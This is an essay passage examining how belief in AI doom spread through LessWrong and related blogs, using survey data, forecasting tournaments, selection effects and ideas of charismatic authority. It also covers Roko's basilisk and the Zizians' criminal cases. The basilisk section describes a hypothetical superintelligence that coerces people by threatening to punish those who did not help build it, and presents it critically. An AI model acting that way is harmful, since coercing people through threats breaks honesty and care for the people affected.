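The sums so far depend on the reader being able to judge each step. Alexander doubts that most people can, on most subjects. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his own theories. The case seemed so obviously correct that Alexander could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he found them devastating, and then found the replies to them just as good. He finally stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Some were nearly as brilliant as Velikovsky, but they couldn't all be right, because Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

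Scott Alexander decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would believe the professors. If someone now gives him a good argument that the Bronze Age was completely different from what historians think, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He says Bayes' theorem requires this, because if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, being convinced is not evidence.

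Suppose a reader gives a surprising theory a 10% chance of being true. True theories of this kind convince him 60% of the time, and so do false ones. If the case for the theory convinces him, its probability is still 10%. If false theories convince him only 30% of the time, the probability rises to 18%. For it to reach 50%, false theories would have to convince him no more than about one time in fifteen.

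Few people know how often false arguments convince them, but they can get some idea by reading the best opposing case and seeing whether they change their minds again. Someone who is convinced by Yudkowsky and then just as convinced by Hanson has learned much more about their own judgement than about AI.

The argument applies equally to reassuring essays. A reader who follows it keeps his prior, which is only as reliable as its source, and on AI he can't just copy the experts because they disagree. Alexander trusts his own reasoning except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments, because only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

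A law student who commented on the essay had been researching the history of forced sterilisation in the United States. Almost everyone involved had very convincing arguments for it, and the Supreme Court upheld it. The only dissenting judge, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons.

### The readers who stay

A group can also become sure of itself because the doubters leave. The economist Philip Trammell describes what happens when people hear a long argument for an unusual belief. Those who find the first part weak lose interest. The rest ask for the next part, and some of them leave after hearing it. If 1,000 people start and a fifth of those remaining leave at each of five steps, about 328 are left at the end.

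| Step | Readers who hear it | Readers who leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 |

At the end, 328 people are left, and they can truthfully say that everyone who followed the whole argument agrees with its conclusion. They can also tell any of the 672 who left that four out of five people who considered that person's objection found it unconvincing. The objections are spread over five steps, so no single one looks serious. Yet if all 1,000 had listened to the end, about two-thirds would have rejected at least one step.

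Critics tend to leave early whether the belief is true or false, so Trammell's point isn't an argument against AI doom. But it does mean that agreement among people who know the argument well is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky's belief that critics have missed a step will often seem right to people who stayed, because the critics who left early haven't heard the later steps.

Defenders of the community reply that people have been arguing about AI risk for a long time, and that rationalists look for flaws in their own beliefs more than most groups do. This reply has some merit, since Hanson and Christiano both went through the argument in detail and still disagreed with large parts of it. Their opinions deserve more weight than those of people who gave up on the argument early or joined the community because it convinced them.

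Selection also complicates the evidence from surveys. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he contacted. Of these, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals make resources and survival useful. The people least familiar with such ideas were the least worried, and he concludes that explaining the concepts clearly would be a good place to start. But people who aren't worried have little reason to read about AI safety, and many of the safety researchers in his sample came from a fellowship he belonged to.

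Alexander found the same pattern in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, which tested whether essays about AI risk change people's minds. He suggests that people study the subject partly because they think it matters. The essays made participants 0.5 points more concerned on average. The thousand or so who were only a little familiar with the idea became 0.8 points more concerned, which he didn't consider very different. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. So reading an essay changes people's minds only a little, and ignorance of the argument doesn't explain most of the doubt about it.

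### Putting both sides in the same room

In theory, a long discussion between people who disagree should avoid both problems, because nobody can leave early and everyone hears the best replies. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two away.

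*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants answered 59 questions alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged the groups so that experts and superforecasters could argue with each other, and everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers offered prizes. Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament* that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to lead them to agree on good answers, but this didn't happen.

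AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risk from AI. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Yudkowsky's estimate is far higher than either.

The institute has since checked the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so their records don't show which group to believe about extinction. Both groups underestimated AI progress, though, and the superforecasters did so by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved.

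| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave the actual results between two and three and a half times as much probability. The three ratios can't be multiplied to give odds of 17 to one in the experts' favour, because the tests all measure the progress of the same models, so the results aren't independent. Faster progress makes powerful AI more likely to arrive soon, but it doesn't show that the AI will be hostile.

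A 2024 follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, looked for the reasons. The institute brought together 22 people. Those very worried about AI were all experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The answer to one of the best questions they found could be expected to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one.

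These two estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, but moderate disagreement about every step could produce that gap without either group being unreasonable. Eight steps at 82% each come to 20%, and eight steps at 43% each come to 0.12%. Field's survey suggests that people accept or reject the steps together. His experts fell into two clusters. Some expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, and tended to think that we can always switch them off and that people exaggerate the risks. Others expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards survival and control. Someone who changes their mind about one step may have to reconsider the rest, which is hard to do in a conversation.

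The two groups in the 2024 study were much closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as human extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. Many of the sceptics seem to think that the danger is real but unlikely this century.

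## How did the ideas reach readers, and what did they come to believe?

Most readers found the blogs through a link from another blog, a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction or a friend's recommendation, and only later came across the argument for AI doom. LessWrong's members have surveyed each other in most years since 2009, and they usually ask how people found the site.

| Survey | People who took part | There since Overcoming Bias | Harry Potter novel | Link from a blog or other site | Friend |
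|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 28% | 18% | 24% | 11% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 22% | 22% | 24% | 12% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 17% | 24% | 23% | 15% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 14% | 26% | 31% | 13% |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 8% | 26% | 36% | 13% |
| 2024 | 279 | 8% | 22% | 33% | 13% |

The others used a search engine, gave a different answer or skipped the question. For 2016 and 2024, the links column combines several narrower answers, such as Reddit and Slate Star Codex. The 2016 survey was much larger because its organiser also invited readers who had moved to other blogs.

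### Links and votes

Overcoming Bias had a potential audience among economists from the start. Hanson's colleague and co-author Tyler Cowen ran Marginal Revolution, one of the most popular economics blogs, and another colleague, Bryan Caplan, wrote for Econlib. When an established blogger linked to a post, some of that blogger's regular readers followed the link, and Yudkowsky's links to his own earlier posts led them to more. Nobody counted these readers at the time, but 302 respondents to the 2011 survey said they had been around since Overcoming Bias.

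Few people came to LessWrong straight from economics blogs. In the site's 2011 survey, 134 people named the blog that had sent them there. Common Sense Atheism was the most common answer, with 18 people, while six named the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Luke Muehlhauser wrote Common Sense Atheism, which examined arguments about the existence of God, before he ran Yudkowsky's institute. Its readers already liked long arguments about whether a widespread belief was true, and 83% of the people who took the survey were atheists.

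Reddit and Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, let members submit links, including links to old essays, and vote on them. A link that gets enough votes quickly reaches the front page, where many people see it. In the 2016 survey, 55 people said they had come to LessWrong through Reddit and 47 through Hacker News, about 5% of those who answered. People who read one essay and never returned wouldn't have taken the survey, so these sites probably showed the essays to far more people than that.

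Votes on LessWrong helped decide which posts and comments newcomers saw. In 2012 the site began to take points from members who replied to heavily downvoted comments. In that year's survey, 178 people approved of the rule and 194 disapproved. It discouraged pointless quarrels, but it could also penalize members for discussing an unpopular objection.

Most LessWrong readers never joined the discussion, so a small minority wrote the arguments in the comments. LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* puts the site's peak traffic at over 15,000 page views a day. Nearly half of respondents to the 2012 survey had never posted or commented, and 85% of respondents in 2016 hadn't commented in the past year.

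### The Harry Potter novel

Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* free on a fan-fiction site, chapter by chapter, between 2010 and 2015. In his version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at the school for wizards determined to investigate magic by experiment. Early on, he gives Hermione a puzzle that psychologists use. He tells her that 2, 4, 6 fits a rule, and she can test other sets of three numbers until she thinks she knows the rule. She tests only sets that fit her guess, so she doesn't discover that any three rising numbers fit the rule.

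Readers could learn many of the habits in the Sequences from the novel without reading anything about AI. Those who wanted more could easily find the blog, because Yudkowsky used its name, "Less Wrong", as his pen name. Readers could review each chapter as it came out, which gave them a reason to keep coming back. For *HP*, a statistical analysis of the novel's reviews, Gwern collected 33,332 of them from the fan-fiction site in 2017.

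By 2014, 60% of respondents to LessWrong's survey had read the novel. In the 2024 survey, nearly ten years after the novel ended, eight of the 42 people who had joined in the past year had come through it and nine through Alexander's blogs. In 2012, Alexander checked whether the novel attracted more women. Women made up 14% of the people who had come through it and about 10% of all respondents, a difference he considered minor.

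### Slate Star Codex

By the end of 2014, Slate Star Codex was sending LessWrong more readers than any other blog. It also had a large audience that never used the forum. In 2016, 1,950 people answered a question about which rationalist sites they were active on, and 832 named Slate Star Codex while 353 named LessWrong.

The blog attracted readers with posts on psychiatry, politics and medical research, and people who subscribed for those subjects also received the posts about AI. The audience grew large, judging by Alexander's reader surveys, which had 649 responses in 2014 and about 8,000 a year from 2018 to 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) reported 5,981 responses, and its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reported 5,975. LessWrong's 2024 survey had 279, down from 558 the year before, when its organiser had promoted it a little more. The comparison exaggerates the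 difference between the two audiences, since Alexander emails his survey to every subscriber.

The audiences of LessWrong and Alexander's blog overlap. Of the 186 people in LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results*, 47.8% had also taken Alexander's survey. Readers of Alexander's blog are less libertarian than their reputation suggests. Han reports that in 2024 about 20% called themselves libertarian, 35% liberal and 30% social democratic.

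### Meetings and effective altruism

Yudkowsky's institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. The speakers included optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, so the audience could hear about superintelligence from people who looked forward to it. The surveys didn't list the summits as a way of finding LessWrong, so it is hard to say how many readers the conference brought in.

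Volunteers also organised local meetups, usually held in a café or somebody's home and announced on LessWrong. In the 2014 survey, 479 of 1,503 respondents had been to at least one. Since most people heard of meetups through the site, the meetings probably did more to keep readers than to recruit them. By 2016, 129 people had dated somebody they met through the community. Having friends and partners in a group gives readers reasons to stay that are unrelated to its arguments.

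Effective altruism made the AI argument relevant to people who wanted to do good with their money. A donor who wants the best result per dollar and believes that people not yet born matter may conclude that preventing extinction is a bargain. In LessWrong's 2013 survey, 412 effective altruists had given an average of $800 to Yudkowsky's institute or CFAR in the past year, compared with $53 for 853 other respondents. A few large gifts account for most of the money, and at least three-quarters of respondents had given nothing to either organisation. In a separate survey of effective altruists, the institute ranked fourth by total donations from respondents in 2013, behind three charities that help people in poor countries.

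### Who were the readers?

| | 2011 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 1,090 | 1,503 | 279 |
| Median age | 25 | 26 | 31 |
| Male | 89% | 87% | 92% |
| Students | 43% | 37% | 19% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Work or study in AI | 4% | 3% | 15% |

The readers have been mostly young, male and well educated, and many work with computers. *2022 Survey Results* suggests that people find LessWrong and then age out of it. The number of respondents working in AI hardly changed, at 43, 42 and 41. Their share rose sharply because far fewer other people answered in 2024, so the table can't show whether the site had become more attractive to AI researchers.

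### Which catastrophe did they fear?

LessWrong's surveys asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The table gives the four most common choices out of eight, as a share of the people who chose a disaster. The 2016 figures come from *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016).

| Survey | People who chose | Engineered pandemic | AI | Nuclear war | Environmental collapse |
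|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 985 | 20% | 18% | 15% | 15% |
| 2012 | 1,086 | 25% | 15% | 14% | 16% |
| 2013 | 1,510 | 25% | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| 2014 | 1,386 | 22% | 18% | 17% | 16% |
| 2016 | 1,542 | 23% | 18% | 21% | 16% |

When surveys had readers choose the likeliest disaster before 2100, AI never came first, even though Yudkowsky had founded the site partly to prepare them for the subject. At least four in five chose something else every time. But these results understate their worry in two ways. Readers could choose only the likeliest disaster, so someone who thought a pandemic slightly likelier than an AI catastrophe counted only as a vote for the pandemic. The question also left out disasters after 2100. From 2011 to 2016, the median guess for the arrival of superintelligence, which the surveys called the Singularity, was between 2080 and 2090, so many readers may have expected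 any AI disaster to come too late to count.

Participants also estimated the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without any such catastrophe, which avoids the first problem. The median answer was 80% in all five surveys. Since AI was only one of the dangers included, at least half of the participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100 at 20% or less. That is a lot of risk by most people's standards, but it is far from the near-certainty that Yudkowsky later expressed.

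In 2014, readers rated the mission of Yudkowsky's institute 3.9 out of 5 on average (1,412 people) and its effectiveness 3.2 (1,336 people). Their donations did not closely match their fears or his priorities. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports that 254 people had given about $484,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation in the past year, and 100 had given about $142,000 to the institute. Six people had given a total of $491 to charities working against nuclear war, although more readers feared nuclear war than AI. People may give more when they know of a charity they trust, so donations are a poor measure of what worries them.

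Many readers also wanted to hear less about AI. Of the 1,459 people who said in 2016 what they would like from a successor to LessWrong, 31% wanted less attention to AI, 13% wanted more, and the rest wanted about the same. One respondent to the 2012 survey described the site as "Social skills philosophy and AI theorists on the same site, not noticing each other."

These answers all predate ChatGPT, and readers' estimates may have risen since. Comments under posts are a poor guide to readers' views. Alexander found in 2025 that people in the Astral Codex Ten comment section constantly demanded harsher punishments for criminals, while 86% of those who took the survey wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence.

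### Three readers

In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a 2026 podcast interview, Liron Shapira describes how he became convinced. He was a 20-year-old college student interested in software, and already thought of himself as fairly rational, when he came across Overcoming Bias. He met Yudkowsky at about the same time. He is now 38 and hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about AI risk. His p(doom) is 50%, where doom means that everyone dies or humanity loses more than 99% of the value it could have had. He thinks there is about a 40% chance of this by the early 2030s.

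Shapira got the argument from Yudkowsky's posts, but he bases his timeline on later events. He points to GPT-4 in 2023 and to Claude Code, a tool that writes software, as sudden advances whose timing he couldn't have predicted. He expects more of them and doubts that humanity can cope with many. He says that over the past few years he has watched other people partly catch up with Yudkowsky's arguments. His own estimate of the probability of doom is also lower than Yudkowsky's, which is close to 100%.

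Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, knew the same people for years without being persuaded. In *Book Review*, a 2019 post about Tom Chivers's book on the rationalists, he recalls meeting Hanson around 2004 and Yudkowsky around 2006. He considered AI a distraction from climate change and disliked what he saw as the group's "cultier aspects". He gives four reasons for drawing closer later. Alexander and others had stood by him when critics attacked a comment he had written about his fear of women as a young man. Machine learning had made astounding progress. Alexander's blog was full of doubt and self-mockery, so the group looked less like a cult to him. Researchers on AI risk, including his former student Paul Christiano, had started to publish papers with problems he could imagine working on.

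Even so, Aaronson wrote that he still didn't know whether there was a risk worth worrying about. A commenter objected that the defence of Aaronson and the quality of Alexander's writing were good reasons to join a social club, but not an intellectual movement. The objection is fair, though Aaronson wasn't claiming that either was evidence about AI. He said that he could learn nothing from the quarrel about the likelihood of a dangerous AI, and that progress in machine learning had made him take human-level AI in our lifetimes seriously. Three years later he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

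Han, the former fan who tired of the blogs' clichés, had read them for pleasure. Reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* at school had given him a taste for anything that mixed science with the humanities, and the Sequences satisfied it. He noticed how worried the bloggers were about AI, but he kept reading for the writing. His friends read a great deal online but had never heard of the blogs.

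### Persuasion or selection?

All three were already the kind of person the blogs appealed to when they started reading. If such people end up agreeing with Yudkowsky, he may have persuaded them, or the people who disagreed may have stopped reading. The same uncertainty applies to Newcomb's problem, the puzzle about the two boxes. In the 2012 survey, 726 people said they would take only the second box, as Yudkowsky would, and 78 said they would take both. When the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the puzzle in 1969, he reported that people divided almost evenly. LessWrong's readers were clearly unusual, but the survey can't show whether reading the site made them so.

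If the site gradually persuaded people, those who had read it for longer should have agreed with it more. In 2011 long-standing members were more likely than others to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended at length, but less likely to expect that doctors would one day revive people frozen after death, an idea he also supports. In 2013 Ozy Brennan, who helped Alexander with the survey, compared all the numerical answers with each other and found that time in the community was not correlated with anything very interesting. The published results present this as a sign that time in the community didn't change people's views. But the result would be the same if readers made up their minds in the first few weeks, or if people who disagreed left early and new ones kept replacing them.

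The average probability that readers gave to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics fell from 56% in 2011 to 48% in 2014 and 45% in 2016. Yudkowsky's essays on the subject hadn't changed, so the decline probably reflects a wider audience that was less inclined to agree with him.

Many participants also dropped out of the surveys quickly. In 2011, 1,090 people took part, but only 458 respondents in 2012 said they had taken an earlier survey. Those who dropped out may have rejected the arguments, become bored or not bothered with the form. Long arguments lose readers in the same way, and a survey of those who remain cannot count those who left unconvinced.

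Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey has this problem by design, because the foundation asked a selected group of people who worked on long-term risks, or were interested in doing so, what had been important in leading them there. Their answers can show which blogs, books and friends they credit for their interest, but not how many others read the same blogs and took up something else. Alexander's experiment with essays about AI risk is better evidence on persuasion, because he measured people's opinions whether or not they liked what they read. The essays made them slightly more worried on average, which suggests that strong conviction like Shapira's is an unusual response to reading about AI.

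## How much did the movement depend on charismatic leaders?

Readers may accept an argument partly because of who makes it. Some critics think the whole movement believes in AI doom because it believes in Yudkowsky. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) called this kind of influence charismatic authority, in which people obey someone because they think he has extraordinary gifts. It was one of three main reasons he gave for why people obey. The others were custom, which leads subjects to obey a king, and law, which gives a tax official his powers.

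For Weber, charismatic authority exists only as long as followers recognise it. He thought this made it unstable, since a prophet whose prophecies fail soon loses his followers. It doesn't depend on charm, so even a shy person can have it. Weber also used the term without judging whether the leader deserved that authority, so even if Yudkowsky had it, he could still be right about AI.

### What would count as evidence?

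The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking lists traits that people associate with cults, such as a charismatic leader and strong beliefs that most of society doesn't share. He thinks the most extreme cults may have all of the five to ten traits, and that people start calling a group "cult-y" when it has three or four. By that standard, many groups are a little like cults, so it is more useful to look for specific signs that followers depend on a leader.

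One sign that readers deferred to Yudkowsky would be that they agreed with him on subjects where he has no special record. He isn't a physicist, so his defence of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is a fair test. In the 2011 survey, long-standing LessWrong members leaned towards his view on many-worlds but tended not to share his hopes of reviving frozen bodies. The typical reader was also much less worried than he was about AI, the subject he had thought about longest.

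Rationalists have a special vocabulary, and Han thinks some of it has become a way to signal membership. This is weak evidence, because sailors and surgeons have special vocabularies too. Jargon does more harm when people use it to dismiss criticism without answering it, as they can with "inferential distance".

Followers of a charismatic leader also tend to make large sacrifices. Ozy Brennan interviewed Mike Blume for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk, August 2025). Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined an early rationalist group house, and he remembers getting out of bed because the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. He made the effort for a cause, with his housemates' help, and it did him good. Most readers sacrificed much less, and the surveys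 found that few of them gave money to Yudkowsky's institute or CFAR.

If doubters suffered for their doubts, that would also be a sign of charismatic authority. LessWrong's readers can vote down comments they dislike, as on many sites. But Yudkowsky once used his control of the site to stop a discussion entirely, and people who know nothing else about LessWrong have often heard of the incident.

### Roko's basilisk

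On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko posted an argument about a future superintelligence that is otherwise kind to people. The sooner someone builds it, the more good it can do, so it would want people in the past to have worked harder on it. It can't send them a threat, but they may be able to work out in advance that it would punish anyone who knew it might exist and didn't help. If that frightens them into helping, the threat works even though nobody sent it. Someone who has never heard the argument can't respond to the threat, so reading the post supposedly put the reader in danger. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills people with its stare.

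Roko based this argument on Yudkowsky's ideas about decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky decides as though his choice determined what Omega had predicted. Roko reasoned that agents who can predict each other this well might cooperate with or blackmail each other without ever meeting.

The argument fails at several points. Yudkowsky pointed out that no human can predict a superintelligence in the detail with which Omega predicts its players, and that once the machine exists, punishing people who didn't help would take effort and couldn't make it exist any sooner. Other readers imagined a second AI whose purpose was to prevent the first, and anyone can imagine one that punishes people for helping with the basilisk. Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case there is a hell, has the same weakness, because there are many possible gods.

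Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted his post and banned the subject from LessWrong for five years. Roko had mentioned somebody who was having nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky didn't want other readers to become obsessed, and he worried that some version of the argument might work. Roko later wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas".

The ban made the post famous, and because LessWrong's members couldn't explain on their own site why the argument was bad, other people told the story. Many of them described the rationalists as terrified. In July 2014 Slate ran an article headlined "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Gwern, a longtime member, wrote that only a few people on LessWrong seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that everyone was sure they knew who was affected without knowing any such people. In 2015 Rob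 Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, wrote that Roko had meant the scenario as a reason not to build such an AI. That year the singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video. Elon Musk thought of the same pun in 2018, and the two began dating.

Yudkowsky could stop the discussion because he ran the site, so the ban is an example of what Weber called authority based on rules. It would have been a sign of charismatic authority if readers had taken the danger seriously on his word, but few did. The ban still reflects badly on him, because he had spent years teaching people to face unwelcome ideas and then decided that this one was too dangerous for them to discuss.

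### A religion, a fandom or a set of ideas?

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied Roko's basilisk as a case of implicit religion, a commitment that takes a religious form though its holders may not think of it as religious. In a 2018 article she compared it with Pascal's wager. A Slate writer argued that Yudkowsky and much of LessWrong expected the future to produce "the machine equivalent of God itself". Some rationalists gather every December for a secular solstice, with songs about human progress and the dangers ahead. Anna Salamon of CFAR told the New York Times that people expect AI either to bring utopia or to kill everybody. She thought this was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

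The resemblance to prophecy helps explain why the belief in AI doom grips people, but it isn't evidence for or against that belief. People who warned in the 1950s that a few men could destroy civilisation in an afternoon with nuclear weapons also sounded like prophets, and the danger was real.

Han's account of imitators who copy Yudkowsky's tricks and catchphrases suggests a fandom. Many readers came to LessWrong through his Harry Potter fan fiction, and in 2009 a member posted "Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts", a list of jokes modelled on those about the film star Chuck Norris. Fans can adore an author, argue about him, ignore his advice and then get bored, as Han did. Fandom describes casual readers better than religion does, but it doesn't explain the readers who changed careers because of the arguments, since few fans of a novel do that.

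Some rationalists think the ideas were the main attraction. In 2025, Cade Metz, the New York Times reporter whose plan to print Alexander's surname had led Alexander to delete Slate Star Codex, interviewed rationalists for a book. Zack Davis, who knew the community from its early days, published some of his emails and conversations with Metz. Metz was amazed that Yudkowsky had set out in the early 2000s to create a community of people alert to the dangers of AI and had succeeded, and he was interested in the comparison with religion. Davis asked why, in that case, Metz was writing a book about Yudkowsky's influence and not that of Ray Kurzweil, whose hopes for immortality and superintelligence sound much more like religion. Yet people stopped hearing about the Singularity Summit after Kurzweil's Singularity University bought it from Yudkowsky's institute in 2012.

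Davis doesn't think Yudkowsky is much more charismatic than Kurzweil. He thinks Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning seemed credible to people in Silicon Valley who were already used to scientific and technical language. He suspects that Yudkowsky had to write them because most educated people mistakenly think of religion when they first hear about superintelligence. According to Davis, many readers took the argument as a literal description of the world, like a warning about an asteroid.

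Michael Vassar, who once ran the Singularity Institute, gave Metz a less flattering explanation of Yudkowsky's fame. He said that Kurzweil's predictions had sounded ridiculous and come true, while Yudkowsky had become more famous without a similar record. Vassar guessed that someone can become famous faster by warning of an apocalypse than by being right.

Comparing Kurzweil and Yudkowsky can't settle the question, because they differed in more than their ideas. Kurzweil expected things to go well, so his readers had little to do except wait. Yudkowsky gave his readers a forum, a training programme and an urgent problem to work on. Vassar's explanation fits Yudkowsky's recent fame better than his early following, since most of the early readers who took the surveys thought some other disaster was more likely.

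A theory can also attract people the way a charismatic leader does. The argument for AI doom concerns the whole future of humanity, and those who accept it can see themselves as among the few people who understand the danger. They can therefore stay committed to it even if they have no respect for Yudkowsky.

### Yudkowsky's warnings about cults

Yudkowsky published a series of posts about cults on Overcoming Bias in December 2007. In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", he argues that a group can become cultish without a bad idea or a wicked leader, because people naturally favour insiders and get carried away praising what they love. He says members have to keep resisting these tendencies, just as someone has to keep running the air conditioning to cool a house in summer. He adds that calling the cause "rationality" doesn't protect it.

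In "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", Yudkowsky explains why a group may become more fanatical after an event that ought to discredit it. When the fastest atoms escape from a trap, the rest are colder on average. In the same way, moderates are the first to leave a group in trouble, and then nobody is left to restrain the fanatics. His example is the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand. When her affair with her deputy Nathaniel Branden came out, many of her admirers left with him, and those who stayed believed in her most. Yudkowsky advised groups to tolerate dissenters until well after it seems justified to throw them out.

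In Trammell's example, readers drop out one by one during a long argument, which has the same effect on a group without any scandal. Yudkowsky's advice also applies to his own ban on discussing the basilisk, because the ban gave people who objected to it a reason to leave.

### Why did high-control groups form nearby?

Brennan, a rationalist, counts about half a dozen small groups that formed within the community and developed very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no harm. Brennan thinks the Sequences attract people who want a trustworthy authority to remake their minds and give them a part in saving humanity. They find a community of ordinary people whose techniques are mostly available from a statistics course and a book on cognitive behavioural therapy. Many people who end up in the troubled groups are poor or mentally ill and have few other places to go.

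Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, told Brennan that many rationalists think mainstream experts reason badly. Some try to work everything out for themselves but aren't able to. Others look for somebody who seems to know better. "They do outsource their thinking to others," she said, "but not to the typical authorities."

Such a group doesn't need a charismatic leader. People with experience of Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology, told Brennan that there was no single wrongdoer. Its researchers lived together, mostly dated each other, and kept their work secret even from other teams. Members of some teams examined one another's minds for hours at a time, and one woman who ran these sessions had panic attacks from being examined herself. The researchers used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes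 that pass between people, and over time many came to believe in the occult. Even deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries meant working around somebody's belief in magic. Teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to do better. Brennan thinks the possibility of failing at something outside the group kept their beliefs in touch with reality.

Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, depended more on one man. Its members shared a set of ideas drawn partly from a role-playing game, and he supposedly understood those ideas best.

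Several of Brennan's interviewees also blamed consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act matter. If humanity may soon die out, any sacrifice to prevent that looks small. Brennan advises people to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it gets, especially if it concludes that they may hurt someone. Brennan also recommends "ethical injunctions", rules against doing certain things even when you have a very good argument for them. Yudkowsky had recommended such rules in the Sequences in 2008.

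### The Zizians

Outsiders named the Zizians after the blogger Ziz LaSota. Associated Press' *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group* (2026) quotes her lawyers as saying that she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. According to New Humanist, the group never had more than about a dozen members. Rationalists used to welcome them at gatherings, where they became known for taking thought experiments literally. LaSota considered eating meat akin to murder. She also wrote that she came to believe a coalition of hostile AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world, a fear much like Roko's.

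LaSota's group broke with the rationalists years before anyone died violently. In November 2019, police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside a retreat centre where a rationalist group was holding an event, according to ABC News' *What to know about the killing of a Border Patrol agent*. The protesters said they were protesting sexual misconduct inside the organisation. Salamon told the San Francisco Chronicle that the followers LaSota took with her were "extremely vulnerable and isolated".

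Investigators have linked the Zizians to six deaths since 2022. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (February 2026) reported that seven members were in jail and no case had gone to trial. The table lists the charges related to the deaths.

| Deaths | People charged | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, November 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, with murder | Trial due in January 2027 |
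| Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | Their daughter Michelle, with murder | Charged in June 2026; says she is innocent |
| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder, with murder | Awaiting trial |
| David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, with Maland's murder | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |

Lind was the group's landlord in California. He shot Borhanian while several tenants were attacking him, and prosecutors decided that he had acted in self-defence. They charged Dao and Leatham with her murder on the theory that the attackers were responsible for her death (Courthouse News, 2025). Lind was due to testify against them when someone stabbed him to death. Border Patrol agent Maland stopped Bauckholt's car in Vermont, and both died in the shootout that followed. According to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist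 Zizian group with murder*, the prosecutor in the Zajko case said that his office had no "smoking gun" but had collected evidence piece by piece for years.

No prosecutor has charged LaSota with any of the killings. She faces a charge of obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths and a federal gun charge, to which she has pleaded not guilty. Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* that in November 2026 she took over her own defence in the gun case.

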